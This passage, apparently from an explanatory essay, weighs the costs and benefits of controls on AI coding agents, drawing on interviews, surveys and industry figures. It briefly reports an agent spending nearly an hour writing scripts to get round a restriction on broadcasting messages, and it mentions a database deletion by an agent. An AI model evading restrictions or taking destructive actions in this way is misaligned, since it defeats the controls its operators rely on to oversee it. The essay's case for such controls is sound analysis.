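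Users can see a new feature but not the harm that a control prevents. If an approval step at Railway had stopped the PocketOS deletion, the rental companies would have done business as usual that Saturday. Users do notice when a control causes delays or blocks legitimate work, so a product manager may hear many complaints about it and no praise.

If a company expects an agent to cause a $500,000 loss about once every ten years, it could reasonably spend up to $50,000 a year on a control that would prevent it. But in most years there would have been no loss anyway, so the spending would appear to have achieved nothing. The company also has to estimate the risk before it has had an incident, whereas it can count a feature's sales or users within weeks.

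Even within a team, much of the work is hard to see in the results. One interviewee told Lyu and colleagues that people spend a lot of time building the environments for testing agents, but "that effort is not visible" in the dataset and score that result. Measures of output can make this worse. At another interviewee's organisation, AI-generated code grew from about four million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, and the interviewee couldn't say what it was worth. A manager who rewarded volume would favour people who generate code over those who prevent mistakes or review other people's work.

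Some teams skip controls even though they understand the danger. One interviewee told Lyu and colleagues that "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed". Another described an agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a way around a restriction on broadcasting messages. Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the main problem, since about 81% of survey respondents rated it effective to enforce high-risk limits outside the prompt, for example by intercepting tool calls or restricting permissions.

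Davis and colleagues propose judging agent projects by "governed throughput" instead of the amount of code. A manager would ask whether the team had turned recurring failures into reusable controls, and whether later work had benefited. This would give engineers some credit for a control that stops a repeated mistake, but less for one that guards against a rare disaster that has not happened yet.

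### Whether controls increase output

The main argument for seeing controls as more than overhead is that they let people give agents more freedom. Lopopolo argues that strict boundaries between parts of the code are "what allows speed without decay". Companies usually postpone such boundaries until they have hundreds of engineers, but his team needed them early because its agents copied whatever patterns they found, including bad ones. Once the team wrote a rule into the project, it applied to every agent's work.

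In the Purdue project, for example, the professor had agents convert the whole web interface, about 100,000 lines, to another programming language in two days. The project's checks found no defects afterwards. Without those checks, he could hardly have accepted so large a change unread. The higher output of auto mode's users also fits the argument, though auto mode may not have caused it.

Other evidence is less favourable. Activity in the professor's repository rose while he was building the first versions and fell in the final stage, when he concentrated on structure and tests, though that may only mean that the work had changed. Augment Code's *The State of AI-Native Engineering in 2026* (2026) found that teams of 201 to 1,000 people were most likely to have agents follow structured workflows with an engineer's oversight. They also had the lowest share of AI-generated code, 37% compared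 with 48% overall. Augment Code, which sells a coding agent, suggests that governance slowed them down, but large teams differ from small ones in many other ways.

A company can also produce more code without getting more working software. Augment Code cites figures from CircleCI, an automated build and testing service, that show average throughput rising 59% in a year. Over the same period, the success rate on the main branch, the shared version of the code, fell to 70.8%, its lowest in five years. Stronger checks might give a company more usable code even if they reduce the total amount.

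Controls can also become obsolete. People told Lyu and colleagues that rules written to compensate for a weak model may hold back a stronger one. A team therefore has to keep testing whether each control is still useful, which adds work. Limits on what an agent may do are less likely to become obsolete, because an agent that issues refunds shouldn't have access to payroll, however good its model is.

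The argument that controls increase output is strongest for controls that help an agent finish its task, such as tests that reveal a bug while the agent can still fix it. Engineering teams already have reasons to build these. Lopopolo's team has few checks that block a change from joining the shared code, because waiting would slow the team more than correcting a mistake later. That is reasonable for an internal product whose code the team can repair, but a mistaken payment or a deleted database is much harder to correct. A control on such actions may never increase output, so a company has to fund it for the losses it prevents. Managed services can reduce the work, since Google's policy engine takes only minutes to switch on, but the company still has to decide on the rules and test them.
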